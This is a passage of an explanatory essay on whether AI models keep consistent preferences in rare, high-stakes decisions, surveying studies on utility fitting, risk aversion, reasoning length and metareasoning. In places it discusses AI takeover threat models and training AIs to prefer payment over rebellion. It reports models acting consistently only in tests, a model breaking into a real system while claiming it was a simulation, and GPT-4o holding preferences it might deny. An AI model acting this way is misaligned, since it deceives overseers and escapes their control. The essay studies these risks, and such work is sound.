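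Language models have shown a similar weakness. In the 2023 paper *Embers of Autoregression*, Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4, then one of the best models, to decode messages in a simple cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the messages that were likely sequences of words but only 13% of the unlikely ones, even though the decoding steps are the same for both. A year later the team tested o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It did much better, especially on rare versions of common tasks, but it was still more accurate when the correct answer was a likely sequence of words.

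These experiments measure accuracy, but they are relevant to coherence because an agent with this weakness may treat two problems with the same structure differently. The improvement from GPT-4 to o1 suggests that the weakness shrinks as models get better at following a general method.

Some evidence suggests that a general method can carry over from one subject to another. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared how 20 language models chose between risky options. The reasoning models mostly chose like an agent that maximises its expected payoff. Their choices depended little on the order of the options or on whether the question described the outcomes as gains or losses. Conversational models were less rational and more sensitive to such details. Comparisons between pairs of open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was a key reason for the difference.

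This supports the second prediction, since training on mathematics made models more consistent at something other than mathematics. But a gamble with stated odds and prizes is still close to a mathematics problem, while a government deciding how to answer an ultimatum isn't given the odds.

### Do larger models have more consistent preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for consistency across a much wider range of subjects. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked about each pair several times, in both orders, because models sometimes change their answers.

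They then tried to explain each model's choices with a single set of utilities. In their statistical model, every outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for some randomness. The chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility one unit higher than y, and both have a variance of 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. The better this formula predicts choices that the researchers held back, the closer the model is to having one consistent ranking.

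On this measure, larger and more capable models were more consistent. They were also more decisive and had fewer circular preferences. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1% of them.

Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility, even when the question did not state the odds. For example, the value a model placed on a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of the values it placed on individual candidates winning, weighted by their chances. This requires a model's judgement of a broad event to fit its judgements of the particular ways the event could happen.

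Some of the preferences were ones no developer would have chosen. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny this preference if asked directly. These preferences show the danger that comes with the second prediction, because they fit together but nobody had planned them or knew about them until researchers compared thousands of answers.

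Ajayi and colleagues doubt that these results show coherent values. They argue that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices, and that the real test is whether the preferences extend sensibly to new cases. They rewrote each statement in seven steps, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 unrelated statements. A model with coherent preferences should never choose a more attractive version less often than a less attractive one.

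The 16 tested model configurations passed an average of only 59.5% of the comparisons. The models didn't fail because they misunderstood the steps, since they picked the more attractive of two versions of the same statement about 97% of the time when they had to choose.

Consistency also did not increase steadily with model size. Without reasoning, the smallest version of GPT-5.4 passed 25% of the time, the middle one 54% and the largest 41%. Reasoning before answering raised the smallest version's pass rate to 58%, higher than the largest version's rate without reasoning.

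The test is strict, because one small dip in the seven steps counts as a failure. Most of the curves did rise overall. *Utility Engineering* also drew its sets of three at random from a varied list, so many probably contained outcomes that were far apart in value and easy to rank. Neighbouring steps are closer in value, and confusing them usually does little harm. But Ajayi and colleagues found that models tended to choose decisively in individual comparisons, so the dips do not look like mere hesitation between nearly equal options.

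Consistency also varied a lot between subjects. Without reasoning, models passed 68% of the time on statements about life and species, but only 40% on religion and 38% on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest this is because the texts models learn from contain more disagreement about religion and freedom. If so, a developer could find that an AI has consistent preferences about saving lives and learn little about whether its preferences about liberty are consistent, even though an unprecedented political decision could easily involve both.

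### Are the inconsistencies just noise?

It matters whether a model has one ranking and sometimes slips, or has several rankings and switches between them. Random slips tend to cancel out over many choices, but the effects of switching don't, and people may not know which ranking the model will use in a new kind of situation.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests whether a model's choices fit a single ranking, using a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. If it had a single ranking with the same kind of random noise added to every option, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time, because the gap between A and C is the sum of the two smaller gaps. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b violated this condition on moral dilemmas, even after the researchers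 controlled for other explanations. As the title indicates, several rankings predict models' preferences better than one does.

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) raises a similar problem for software that uses language models to turn a person's description of what they want into numbers. It examines whether one stable utility function, measured in dollars, could reproduce the models' average judgements. Because these are averages, random variation between answers would not be enough to explain a failure.

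Even when a model's stated preferences are consistent, they may not predict what it will do. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the utility measurements on seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. Zhou and Ackerman then asked each model to write essays, translations, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low.

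Promising the models an outcome they favoured did not improve their work, though it should have if their preferences among these outcomes affected how they worked. Judges who could not see the promised outcome preferred the work done for the favourite 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the instructions urged the models to make an effort, judges preferred the resulting work 77% of the time, so the models had not already been doing their best. The quality of the work fell when the prize was funding for something harmful.

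A model may rank outcomes consistently when asked to choose between them but not use that ranking in other kinds of task. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) estimates models' preferences from the actions they choose when the results are uncertain, and finds that these estimates predict later actions much better than the preferences the models state. This method requires observing the model act in a relevant situation, and for an unprecedented decision there may be no such observations.

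### Does behaviour at small stakes predict behaviour at large ones?

Some researchers hope that training an AI on low-stakes choices will make it safe when the stakes are high. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power. Such an AI would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. If it turned out to have bad goals, it might accept a modest payment for cooperating with humans instead of gambling on a rebellion that would probably fail.

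Developers can afford to train an AI only with small prizes, but a rebellion could win it an enormous one. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether risk aversion trained on small prizes would carry over to enormous ones. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on gambles with prizes of up to $100. Then they offered it a choice between a safe option called "Cooperate" and a risky one with a prize up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. To make such figures meaningful, they told the model to treat them as standing for correspondingly large amounts of resources.

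Before training, the model chose to cooperate about 2% of the time. The results afterwards depended on the method:

| Method | How often the model cooperated |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Imitating examples of risk-averse choices (supervised fine-tuning) | about 70% |
| Training that also uses ties between options | about 70% |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation) | 52% |
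| Adjusting the model's internal activity while it runs (activation steering) | 39% |

Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in larger and smaller versions of the model and in models from Google and Meta. This is impressive evidence for the second prediction, because the model applied at least part of what it had learned to prizes much bigger than any it had trained on.

It is still not good enough for a safeguard. If an AI cooperated 70% of the time and faced three independent opportunities to rebel, it would have only a 34% chance of cooperating every time. The test was also easier than a real opportunity would be. The prizes were new, but the model still chose between written gambles with stated odds, much as in training. With a real opportunity, an AI might have to notice for itself that it could rebel, estimate its own chance of success and decide what the payment was worth.

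Models without special training can also behave differently as the stakes rise. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (November 2026), Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues offered models a choice between a fixed sum of money and a gamble with an even chance of paying either of two sums. They raised the gamble's average payoff from $10 to $10 million while keeping its proportions the same. At $10, for example, the gamble paid either $5 or $15.

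A risk-neutral agent would exchange each gamble for its average payoff and no less. Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed within 4% of this at every scale. Four more advanced models grew more cautious:

| Model | Discount accepted for certainty at $10 | Discount accepted for certainty at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0% | about 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
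| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 10% | about 24% |

So Claude Opus 5 would trade the small gamble for about $9.50, but an even chance of $5 million or $15 million for about $8.5 million.

This behavior could still be coherent. An agent whose utility is the logarithm of the payoff would accept a discount of about 13% at every scale, and under another consistent utility function the discount could grow as the sums get larger. But anyone who had tested these models only with small sums would have misjudged how they handle large ones. Mikaelson and colleagues give the example of a risk-neutral fund manager who tests a model on a small account before giving it the whole portfolio.

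Another of their experiments might have given that manager false confidence. They asked models to choose between a fixed number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or none, and varied the wording, the order of the options and the format of the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol hardly changed its choices and behaved as if it were risk-neutral. Older OpenAI models were more cautious, and their choices varied more. GPT-4.1, for instance, would accept about 7.6 tokens in place of the gamble, which was worth 10 on average.

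Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models have become steadier because they are more likely to calculate the expected value, which is the same however the question is worded. Older models were closer to risk-neutral when they could see all the options together or write out their reasoning, both of which make the calculation easier. This looks like the general method that the second prediction describes. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol became more cautious with large sums, so it does not apply the method everywhere. Claude Opus 5 was less steady than the other leading models even on the token gambles. All the gambles also had even odds, whereas the most dangerous decisions often involve a very small chance of disaster.

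An AI's respect for rules may also depend on the stakes. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) analyses a simple agent that weighs the value of completing its task against the importance of a rule. Suppose this agent usually breaks the rule only when the task is worth more than 100 units. If no task in training was worth more than 50, it will appear to have learned to obey. Outside training, it becomes more likely to break the rule as the value of the task rises. By contrast, an agent that sorts situations into types and responds the same way to every situation of a given type won't break the rule more often as the stakes rise, as long as it still sees the situation as the same type. The paper proposes testing which agent a language model resembles by raising the value of the task beyond anything in the model's training.

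The first agent is coherent, since it makes the same trade-off throughout. Its developers would be surprised only because they had never seen it face a task valuable enough to change its choice.

### Are models less consistent on harder problems?

New situations are often difficult as well as unfamiliar, so it would be useful to know what happens to consistency as problems get harder. *The Hot Mess of AI*, which Hägele and colleagues released in early 2026, is the most detailed study of this. It divides a model's errors into two parts:

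error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that answers 13 half the time and 15 the other half has an average answer of 14, so its squared bias is 16 and its variance is 1. Its error-incoherence is 1/17, or about 6%. Another model answers 4 and 16 equally often. Its average is exactly right, so all of its error is variance and its error-incoherence is 100%. A third model, which answers 9.9 and 10.1 equally often, also scores 100%, although its answers are off by only 0.1.

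Hägele and colleagues used versions of this formula suited to each kind of task. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included:

- multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, with the examples in the prompt varied as well as the random sampling
- 500 programming problems, scored by which automatic tests the model's code passed
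- questions about AI safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its goals

Some of the safety questions were open-ended, so there was no clear way to measure bias. For these, the researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how widely the lists were spread.

In every setting, error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could be partly because harder questions need more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared different attempts at the same question. The longer half were clearly less consistent with one another than the shorter half, even though they were about as accurate.

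This does not prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency. On some questions, a long argument may be able to make more wrong answers plausible than a short one can. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long attempt may be a symptom of the model struggling.

Hägele and colleagues sorted general-knowledge questions into groups by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models had lower error-incoherence on the easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed about the same or rose with model size, though this trend was noisy.

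Larger models made fewer errors on the hard questions too. Their error-incoherence could still rise because their bias fell faster than their variance. For example, if a small model has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 4, its error-incoherence is 50%. If a larger one has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 2, its error-incoherence is 67%, even though its answers vary less and its total error is 3 instead of 8.

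Hägele and colleagues saw a stronger version of this in an artificial task. They trained very small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, they became better at heading for the right point on average, but their reliability in reaching it improved more slowly.

### What do critics say about the "Hot Mess" results?

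*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that in most of the experiments, error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as models got larger. With Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, it fell in four of the five groups of general-knowledge questions and rose slightly only in the hardest. The critique also argues that the small networks in the artificial task failed because they lacked ability, so their failures are weak evidence about whether a capable AI would pursue the wrong goal. It adds that a model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias would count as highly incoherent, even though it could be extremely effective.

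One of the paper's co-authors replied that the relationship with size is complex, but the relationship with length is very robust. He also argued that developers try to reduce total error, not control how it divides into bias and variance. That is a fair point, since the measure describes the failures that remain and cannot show how often a model will fail or how much harm a failure will do. These experiments therefore don't provide enough support for the paper's forecast that future failures will look more like accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal.

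Averaging several attempts, where possible, removes much of the variance. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while the bias stayed the same. If a model's squared bias and variance start equal, averaging 32 answers reduces its error-incoherence from 50% to about 3%.

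*The Hot Mess of AI* measures repeatability on difficult tasks. It does not measure novelty, stakes or violations of the axioms. A hard physics question can be of a familiar kind, and a wrong answer has no consequences. A model that repeated the same circular preferences every time would violate the axioms but show no variance.

The results may still apply to decisive situations in one way. An unprecedented decision has no ready answer to recall, so it is likely to need long reasoning. If longer reasoning also comes with less repeatable errors in such decisions, two copies of the same AI could make very different choices in the same crisis, even though only one choice would be carried out.

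### How consistent are models in simulated crises?

In a 2024 study, Aryan Shrivastava, Jessica Hullman and Max Lamparth looked for this kind of variation in war games. They asked five language models to advise on a military crisis in their own words, and compared the meaning of the answers across repeated runs. All five were inconsistent, and some of the plans they recommended had little in common. Turning off random sampling did not solve the problem, because rewording the question without changing its meaning could alter the advice even more than sampling did.

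Those models are now old, and newer ones are much less sensitive to wording when choosing between simple gambles. Recommending different plans is also not always incoherent, since a government may have several equally good options. But if a small change in phrasing switches the recommendation from negotiating to attacking, the adviser is probably not applying one set of preferences to the facts.

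More recent evidence suggests that consistency depends on how clearly a scenario states the stakes. Mikaelson and colleagues wrote realistic scenarios in which models tended to be cautious, then varied the wording. In some versions, a bad result triggered a definite consequence, such as a bridge closing or the authorities seizing a bank. Models hardly changed their choices in these versions. The point at which they switched to the risky option moved by only 0.01 to 0.06 on a scale adjusted for the size of the gamble.

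In other scenarios, a bad result only meant less of something, such as revenue or autonomy, with no description of what would follow. The switching point in these scenarios moved by 0.15 to 0.24. In a scenario about agricultural policy, most of the change came from adding a sentence that gave the model the goal of maximising a particular quantity.

Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively suggest that a clear threshold leaves the model with only one defensible rule, which is never to cross it. Without a threshold, the model has to choose each time between maximising the quantity and holding back, and small details can sway the choice. They tested only three purpose-built scenarios of each kind, so this explanation is far from certain.

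If this is right, high stakes alone do not make a model inconsistent. A model might be very consistent in a grave emergency where everyone knows what must not happen, like an engineer who will not let a reactor exceed its temperature limit. It would be less consistent in a crisis where nobody has yet worked out the limits, as is more likely when the crisis has no precedent.

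## Can an AI reason its way to coherence when it sees that much is at stake?

An AI whose quick answers are inconsistent may do better if it stops to think. The strongest reply to the worry about rare decisions is therefore that an agent does not have to become coherent about them in training, because when it faces a large one, it can spend as much computation as the stakes justify.

Waiting for a crisis before working out a response could be much cheaper than preparing for every kind. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of crisis, each with a 0.1% chance of happening, and working out a consistent response to any one of them costs $100. Preparing for all of them would cost $100,000. An agent that waited would face one crisis on average, so it would spend an average of $100. It would also know the details of the crisis when it worked out its response.

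An AI can reason its way to coherence only if it notices that the decision is important, has time to think about it, and chooses better as a result.

### How much thinking is a decision worth?

In 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating each piece of reasoning as an action with a price. The value of a computation is the improvement it should bring to the decision, minus what it costs. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024), which applies the idea to AI systems, gives the resulting rule: keep doing the most valuable computation available, and act once none is worth its cost. In words:

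value of computation = expected value of the option you would choose after it − expected value of the option you would choose now − cost

For example, an AI choosing between two suppliers expects to save $100 with the first and $90 with the second. If it studied the second supplier's contract, it would learn whether the true saving is $60 or $120, which are equally likely. At $60, it would stay with the first supplier and gain nothing. At $120, it would switch and gain $20. Studying the contract is therefore worth $10 on average, before subtracting the cost of studying it. If every sum were 1,000 times larger, it would be worth $10,000.

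But high stakes do not always make thinking worthwhile. If the contract could only show a saving of $85 or $95, the AI would choose the first supplier either way, so studying the contract would be worth nothing, even if the sums were in billions.

*Learning to select computations* (2017) uses a broader definition, which also counts the best reasoning that could follow. This matters when no single step could change the choice. Suppose the contract has two unclear clauses, each equally likely to add $8 or take away $8. Resolving one can raise the second supplier's saving to $98 at most, too little to change the choice, so an agent that valued each step separately would never start. But resolving both has a one in four chance of raising the saving to $106, which would change the choice.

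Finding the best way for an agent to divide up its thinking is also intractable, as Conitzer and Sandholm prove in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*. Even when each option is extremely simple to evaluate, deciding which ones to think about is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast solution. So an agent needs shortcuts for deciding what to think about, and it will probably have learned them from familiar decisions.

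The agent also has to rely on its own estimates of what it might gain. If it wrongly scores a disastrous option slightly above a harmless one, and is sure of both scores, it will see no reason to think further.

### What happens when the stakes rise a thousandfold?

A simple model shows how much an agent could gain by thinking harder about large decisions. Suppose it spends c units of computation on a decision, at $1 each, and its incoherence rate is 0.2 × c^(−1/2). With one unit it is incoherent 20% of the time, and halving that rate takes four times the computation. The square root is an assumption, based on how the typical error of an average shrinks as you add independent measurements.

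As before, assume that an incoherent choice loses the full stakes, S. The agent should choose c to minimise its expected loss plus what it spends on computation:

total cost = 0.2 × S × c^(−1/2) + c

The total is lowest when c = (S/10)^(2/3), so a decision with $10 at stake should get one unit, and one with $10,000 at stake should get 100.

| Decision | Units of computation | Incoherence rate | Expected loss |
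|---|---|---|---|
| $10 at stake | 1 | 20% | $2 |
| $10,000 at stake, and the agent knows it | 100 | 2% | $200 |
| $10,000 at stake, but the agent takes it for an ordinary decision | 1 | 20% | $2,000 |
| $10,000 at stake, and the agent knows it, but thinking does not help | 100 | 20% | $2,000 |

The agent that recognises the large decision is a tenth as likely to be incoherent in it as in an ordinary decision, but its expected loss is still 100 times as large because the stakes are 1,000 times as high. Thinking longer would be wasteful, because another 100 units of thought would cut the expected loss by only $59.

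If the agent mistakes the decision for an ordinary one, its expected loss rises by the full factor of 1,000. The loss rises just as much if thinking does not help on this kind of problem, and the agent also wastes $100 on computation.

These results depend heavily on how quickly thinking reduces incoherence. If the rate were proportional to 1/c instead of 1/√c, a thousandfold rise in stakes would raise the expected loss only about 32-fold. If it were proportional to c^(−0.1), the loss would rise about 530-fold. In the most favourable case, each extra dollar of computation might halve the rate. Spending ten more dollars would then cut the expected loss on the $10,000 decision from $2,000 to about $2, so high stakes would hardly be a problem.

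### Does trying harder help?

Most experiments on whether money helps people overcome their biases have offered only small prizes. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues offered very large ones. They gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that people often get wrong. In the part with prizes, a random half could win about $1.30 and the rest about $130, more than a typical student's monthly income.

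In one problem, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 shillings more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5. In another, 1% of women have cancer, and a test flags 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. A woman who tests positive has only about an 8% chance of having cancer. Most people give a much higher figure, which is inconsistent with the other probabilities.

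In a third problem, students had to decide which cards to turn over to check a rule about numbers and colours. Another version had the same logic but was about checking which customers in a bar were old enough to drink.

Students playing for the large bonus took about 40% longer, but mostly did no better. The last column of the table shows how well they would have done if their error rates had fallen with thinking time as they do in the worked model.

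| Problem | Extra time with the large bonus | Correct with the small bonus | Correct with the large bonus | Correct if the worked model held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trick questions, such as the bat and ball | 35% | 38% | 48% | 47% |
| Card puzzle, set in a bar | 28% | 59% | 62% | 64% |
| Card puzzle, abstract | 30% | 19% | 14% | 29% |
| Cancer test and similar, with numbers of people and a diagram | 52% | 25% | 33% | 39% |
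| Cancer test and similar, in probabilities | 47% | 11% | 8% | 27% |

The model does quite well on the first two rows and badly on the abstract problems, where extra time doesn't seem to have helped. Only the improvement on the trick questions was statistically significant. For the two abstract problems, Enke and colleagues could rule out gains of more than three or four percentage points. Even with the large bonus, students' estimates still drifted towards an irrelevant number they had just seen.

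Enke and colleagues suggest that many of these problems require the right way of looking at them, which effort alone does not provide. The bat and ball question is different because anyone who doubts the obvious answer can easily check it. Across all prize levels, 57% of students solved the card puzzle when it was set in a bar, compared with 14% for the abstract version. Multiplying the prize by 100 made far less difference.

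This suggests that effort may not make up for novelty, since an unprecedented decision is likely to resemble the abstract puzzle more than the bar scenario. However, the students increased their thinking time by less than half, so the experiment doesn't show what 100 times as much thinking would do. An AI can do that much extra thinking more easily than a person can.

*Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* reports that reasoning models become more accurate on many tasks as they spend more computation on thinking. But the kind of thinking also matters. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave language models probability problems like the one about the cancer test. Asking for several estimates with a weight for each, instead of the estimates alone, raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points. A short breakdown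 of the arithmetic almost eliminated the error.

Breaking a problem into steps requires knowing the steps. The cancer test problem can be solved with a centuries-old formula, but a government facing a new kind of weapon has no such formula, and more thinking may not produce one.

Reasoning can also expose an inconsistency without settling how to remove it. If an AI has circular preferences among obeying its developer, obeying the law and curing a disease, it may notice the circle with enough thought. It can then become coherent by reversing any one of the three pairwise preferences. The theory of coherence does not determine which one, so two copies that both reason carefully could reverse different ones.

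### Would asking the same AI many times help?

An AI can also use extra computation to make many attempts at the same decision and take a majority vote. This can work very well if the attempts go wrong independently. For example, if each attempt at a choice between two options has a 20% chance of being wrong, a vote among 11 attempts is wrong about 1.2% of the time, and a vote among 21 about 0.1%. The error rate roughly halves with every three extra attempts, which is slower than in the most favourable case above but much faster than under the square-root rule.

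Attempts by the same AI are not independent, though, because they all draw on the same training. If a shared misconception makes most attempts wrong in 5% of decisions, no number of votes will reduce the error rate below 5%. With $10,000 at stake, that is an expected loss of at least $500. Averaging has the same limit. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging a model's exam answers removed the variance but left the bias.

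Shared misconceptions are probably more common in unfamiliar situations, where every copy extends the same lessons in the same way. Every copy of KataGo would have misjudged the ring of stones. Their agreement could also mislead anyone who took it as evidence that the answer was right.

Taking a majority vote among an AI's attempts can even create incoherence. If the attempts follow several different rankings, their majority preferences can form a cycle, as a company board's can.

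### Can an agent tell when to think harder?

Chess players seem to have some sense of when thinking will help. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) studied about 12.5 million online games. They used the chess engine Stockfish to find which move looked best in each position after a search one move deep and after a search 15 moves deep. They measured the benefit of thinking as how much the move from the deeper search improved the player's chance of winning.

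Players took longer when this benefit was larger. In games where each player had ten minutes in total, they spent about 6.7 seconds more on a move when a deep search would raise their chance of winning by 40 percentage points than when it would make no difference. They also took longer in positions where they had good reason to expect a benefit, even if the first move they would have considered turned out to be the best. Stronger players adjusted their time more, though the difference was modest.

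So people can often recognise that a decision deserves thought before they have done the thinking. But even for experienced chess players, the correlation within a game between thinking time and the benefit of thinking was only around 0.1 to 0.2. Some dangers only become apparent with deeper search. In one of Russek and colleagues' positions, capturing a pawn with the queen looks best in a quick search, but a deeper one shows that the opponent could reply by sacrificing a rook and forcing checkmate.

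An AI may similarly overlook a decisive situation that looks routine. For example, an AI that approves thousands of requests for computer access each day might not notice that one of them would give a contractor access to a dam's controls. Or it might see the danger and dismiss it, like Claude Mythos 5, which kept insisting that it was in a simulation while it broke into a real system.

Even occasional failures of this kind are expensive. In the worked model, an agent that recognises nine in ten of its $10,000 decisions has an average expected loss of $380 on each, and more than half of this comes from the one in ten it misses. It could avoid missing any by thinking hard about every decision, but if only one in 1,000 is large, this would cost about $100,000 for each $10,000 decision it protects.

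### Looking for the worst outcomes first

An agent thinking about a decision has to choose which possible outcomes to consider. The obvious way is to imagine outcomes in proportion to their probability and average their values. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, show that this can work very badly when one outcome is rare and terrible.

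Their first example is Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver. Surviving brings a small thrill, with a utility of 1, and dying has a utility of minus one billion. Someone who imagined outcomes in proportion to their probability would need to imagine 51 of them to be 99.99% sure of refusing to play, because the player survives in five out of six imagined games on average.

The problem gets much worse as the disaster becomes rarer. If someone riding a motorcycle without a helmet has, say, a one in a million chance of an equally bad outcome, they would have to imagine almost 700,000 rides to have an even chance of considering it. Yet that risk lowers the expected utility of riding by about 1,000, far more than the ride could be worth.

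Lieder and colleagues propose that an agent imagine outcomes in proportion to their probability multiplied by how much they matter. The first outcome it imagines is then death more than 99.99% of the time in Russian roulette, and the disaster at least 99.85% of the time for the motorcycle. To avoid exaggerating the danger too much, the agent gives extreme outcomes less weight when averaging.

People may do something like this. Lieder and colleagues asked participants how many American adults had experienced various events in 2015. The more extreme people considered an event, the more they tended to overestimate it. They overestimated murder more than a hundredfold, while their estimates for headaches were about right. But *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* notes that people who learn from experience usually give rare events too little weight. A related theory by Lieder and others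 also predicted that larger rewards would make people less swayed by irrelevant numbers, but Enke and colleagues tested this and found no such effect.

An AI could be built to consider extreme outcomes first, whether or not people do. The method could save it a lot of computation in a crisis, but only if it already knows what the disaster would be and roughly how bad. If it thought that the motorcycle crash mattered no more than an ordinary ride, it would consider the crash only about once in a million tries. Lieder and colleagues also suggest that extreme events come to mind easily because they leave strong memories, but there are no memories of a disaster that has never happened.

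### Will cheaper computing solve the problem?

Thinking is rapidly becoming cheaper for AI. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

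The rate at which costs fall varies a lot. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of achieving a new level of performance falls about 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another.

In the worked model, the best incoherence rate falls in proportion to the cube root of the price of computing. If computing became 13 times cheaper, the agent would buy about 5.5 times as much of it for the $10,000 decision, and its expected loss would fall from $200 to $85. Computing would have to become a million times cheaper to bring the loss down to $2, the same as for the ordinary decision at the original price. That would take a little over five years if the price fell 13-fold a year, or about nine years if it fell 4.7-fold a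 year.

This is encouraging as long as the stakes don't rise, but people are likely to trust cheaper and more capable AI with bigger decisions. In the model, the expected loss grows if the largest stakes rise by more than the square root of the factor by which the price falls. A 13-fold fall in price therefore makes up for only a 3.6-fold rise in stakes.

Cheaper computing also doesn't help an agent that fails to notice the stakes, or one whose attempts all share the same mistake. And the falling prices are for tests with known answers, where developers can easily check whether extra reasoning helps. Nobody can check an unprecedented decision in the same way.

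Spending more money also doesn't always give an AI more time to think. If the agent in the worked model has to act after four units of thinking instead of 100, its incoherence rate is 10% and its expected loss is $1,000. Running many copies at once may help if they can divide up the problem, but some reasoning has to happen in order because each step depends on the last.

Planning what to think about also takes time. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz, 2021) examines how to divide limited resources between planning how to solve a problem and solving it. An AI advising a government with 48 hours to answer an ultimatum might spend 12 of them deciding which questions to study. That could be time well spent if it avoids days of work on the wrong question, but it leaves only 36 hours to work out the answer.

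### Can an AI rehearse decisions that have never happened?

Developers could avoid some of these problems by having the AI practise on invented high-stakes decisions. According to *Uncertainty and Denial*, planning for an event that may never happen is worthwhile when the benefit of the plan, multiplied by the chance of needing it, exceeds the cost of making it. For example, a plan that would save you $1 million in a crisis with a one in 10,000 chance of happening is worth up to $100.

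A developer can justify spending far more on preparing a plan in advance, because many copies of an AI can use it. If a million copies each have a one in 10,000 chance of facing the crisis, about 100 of them will need the plan. If it is worth up to $1 million each time, preparing it is worth up to $100 million in total, which weakens the case for waiting until each crisis arrives.

Rehearsal could also give an AI what the Nairobi students lacked. An AI that had worked through many invented crises might recognise the structure of a new one, as the students recognised the problem of checking ages in a bar. The practice should probably be varied, since Schut, Russek and colleagues, in *Learning in online chess increases with more time spent thinking*, link faster learning to more diverse experience as well as to time spent thinking.

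Practice at noticing when a decision is large might be especially useful. In the worked model, when the agent recognises 99% of large decisions instead of 90%, its average expected loss falls from $380 to $218, even though its reasoning is no better.

Developers can test an AI's coherence in an invented crisis even if nobody knows the right decision. In a made-up naval blockade, for example, they could ask the AI to compare three responses two at a time and check whether its preferences form a cycle. They could describe the same facts in several ways and see whether its advice changes. If the rival could only back down, hold firm or attack, they could also check that the AI's probabilities for those outcomes add up to 100%. An AI could run some of these checks on itself in a real crisis, if it had time.

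However, developers can rehearse only the kinds of decision they can imagine, or can get an AI to imagine for them. Training KataGo on positions from the attacks that had beaten it did not stop new attackers from winning with variations on the same trick. An AI may also recognise an invented crisis as a test and learn to be consistent only in tests.

Another weakness of invented crises is that their consequences are invented too. The developers of a simulated bank run might assume that depositors always calm down when the government guarantees their money. An AI could practise until it was perfectly consistent about offering the guarantee, then offer it in a real bank run where nobody believed the government could pay.

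## Is incoherence at decisive moments dangerous or protective?

Suppose an advanced AI stays less coherent in unprecedented decisions than in familiar ones, despite broad training, rehearsal and time to think. Some researchers would find this reassuring, because an AI that cannot stick to a goal would have trouble taking over the world. Others would expect it to make terrible mistakes in situations where nobody could correct them.

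### Would failures look like accidents?

People who fear an AI takeover usually assume that a very intelligent AI would also be what Sohl-Dickstein calls "supercoherent", or far more consistent in pursuing its goals than any person or institution. He doubts that it would be. He thinks harm from an AI without a consistent goal is more likely than a takeover, and compares that harm to industrial accidents and misinformation.

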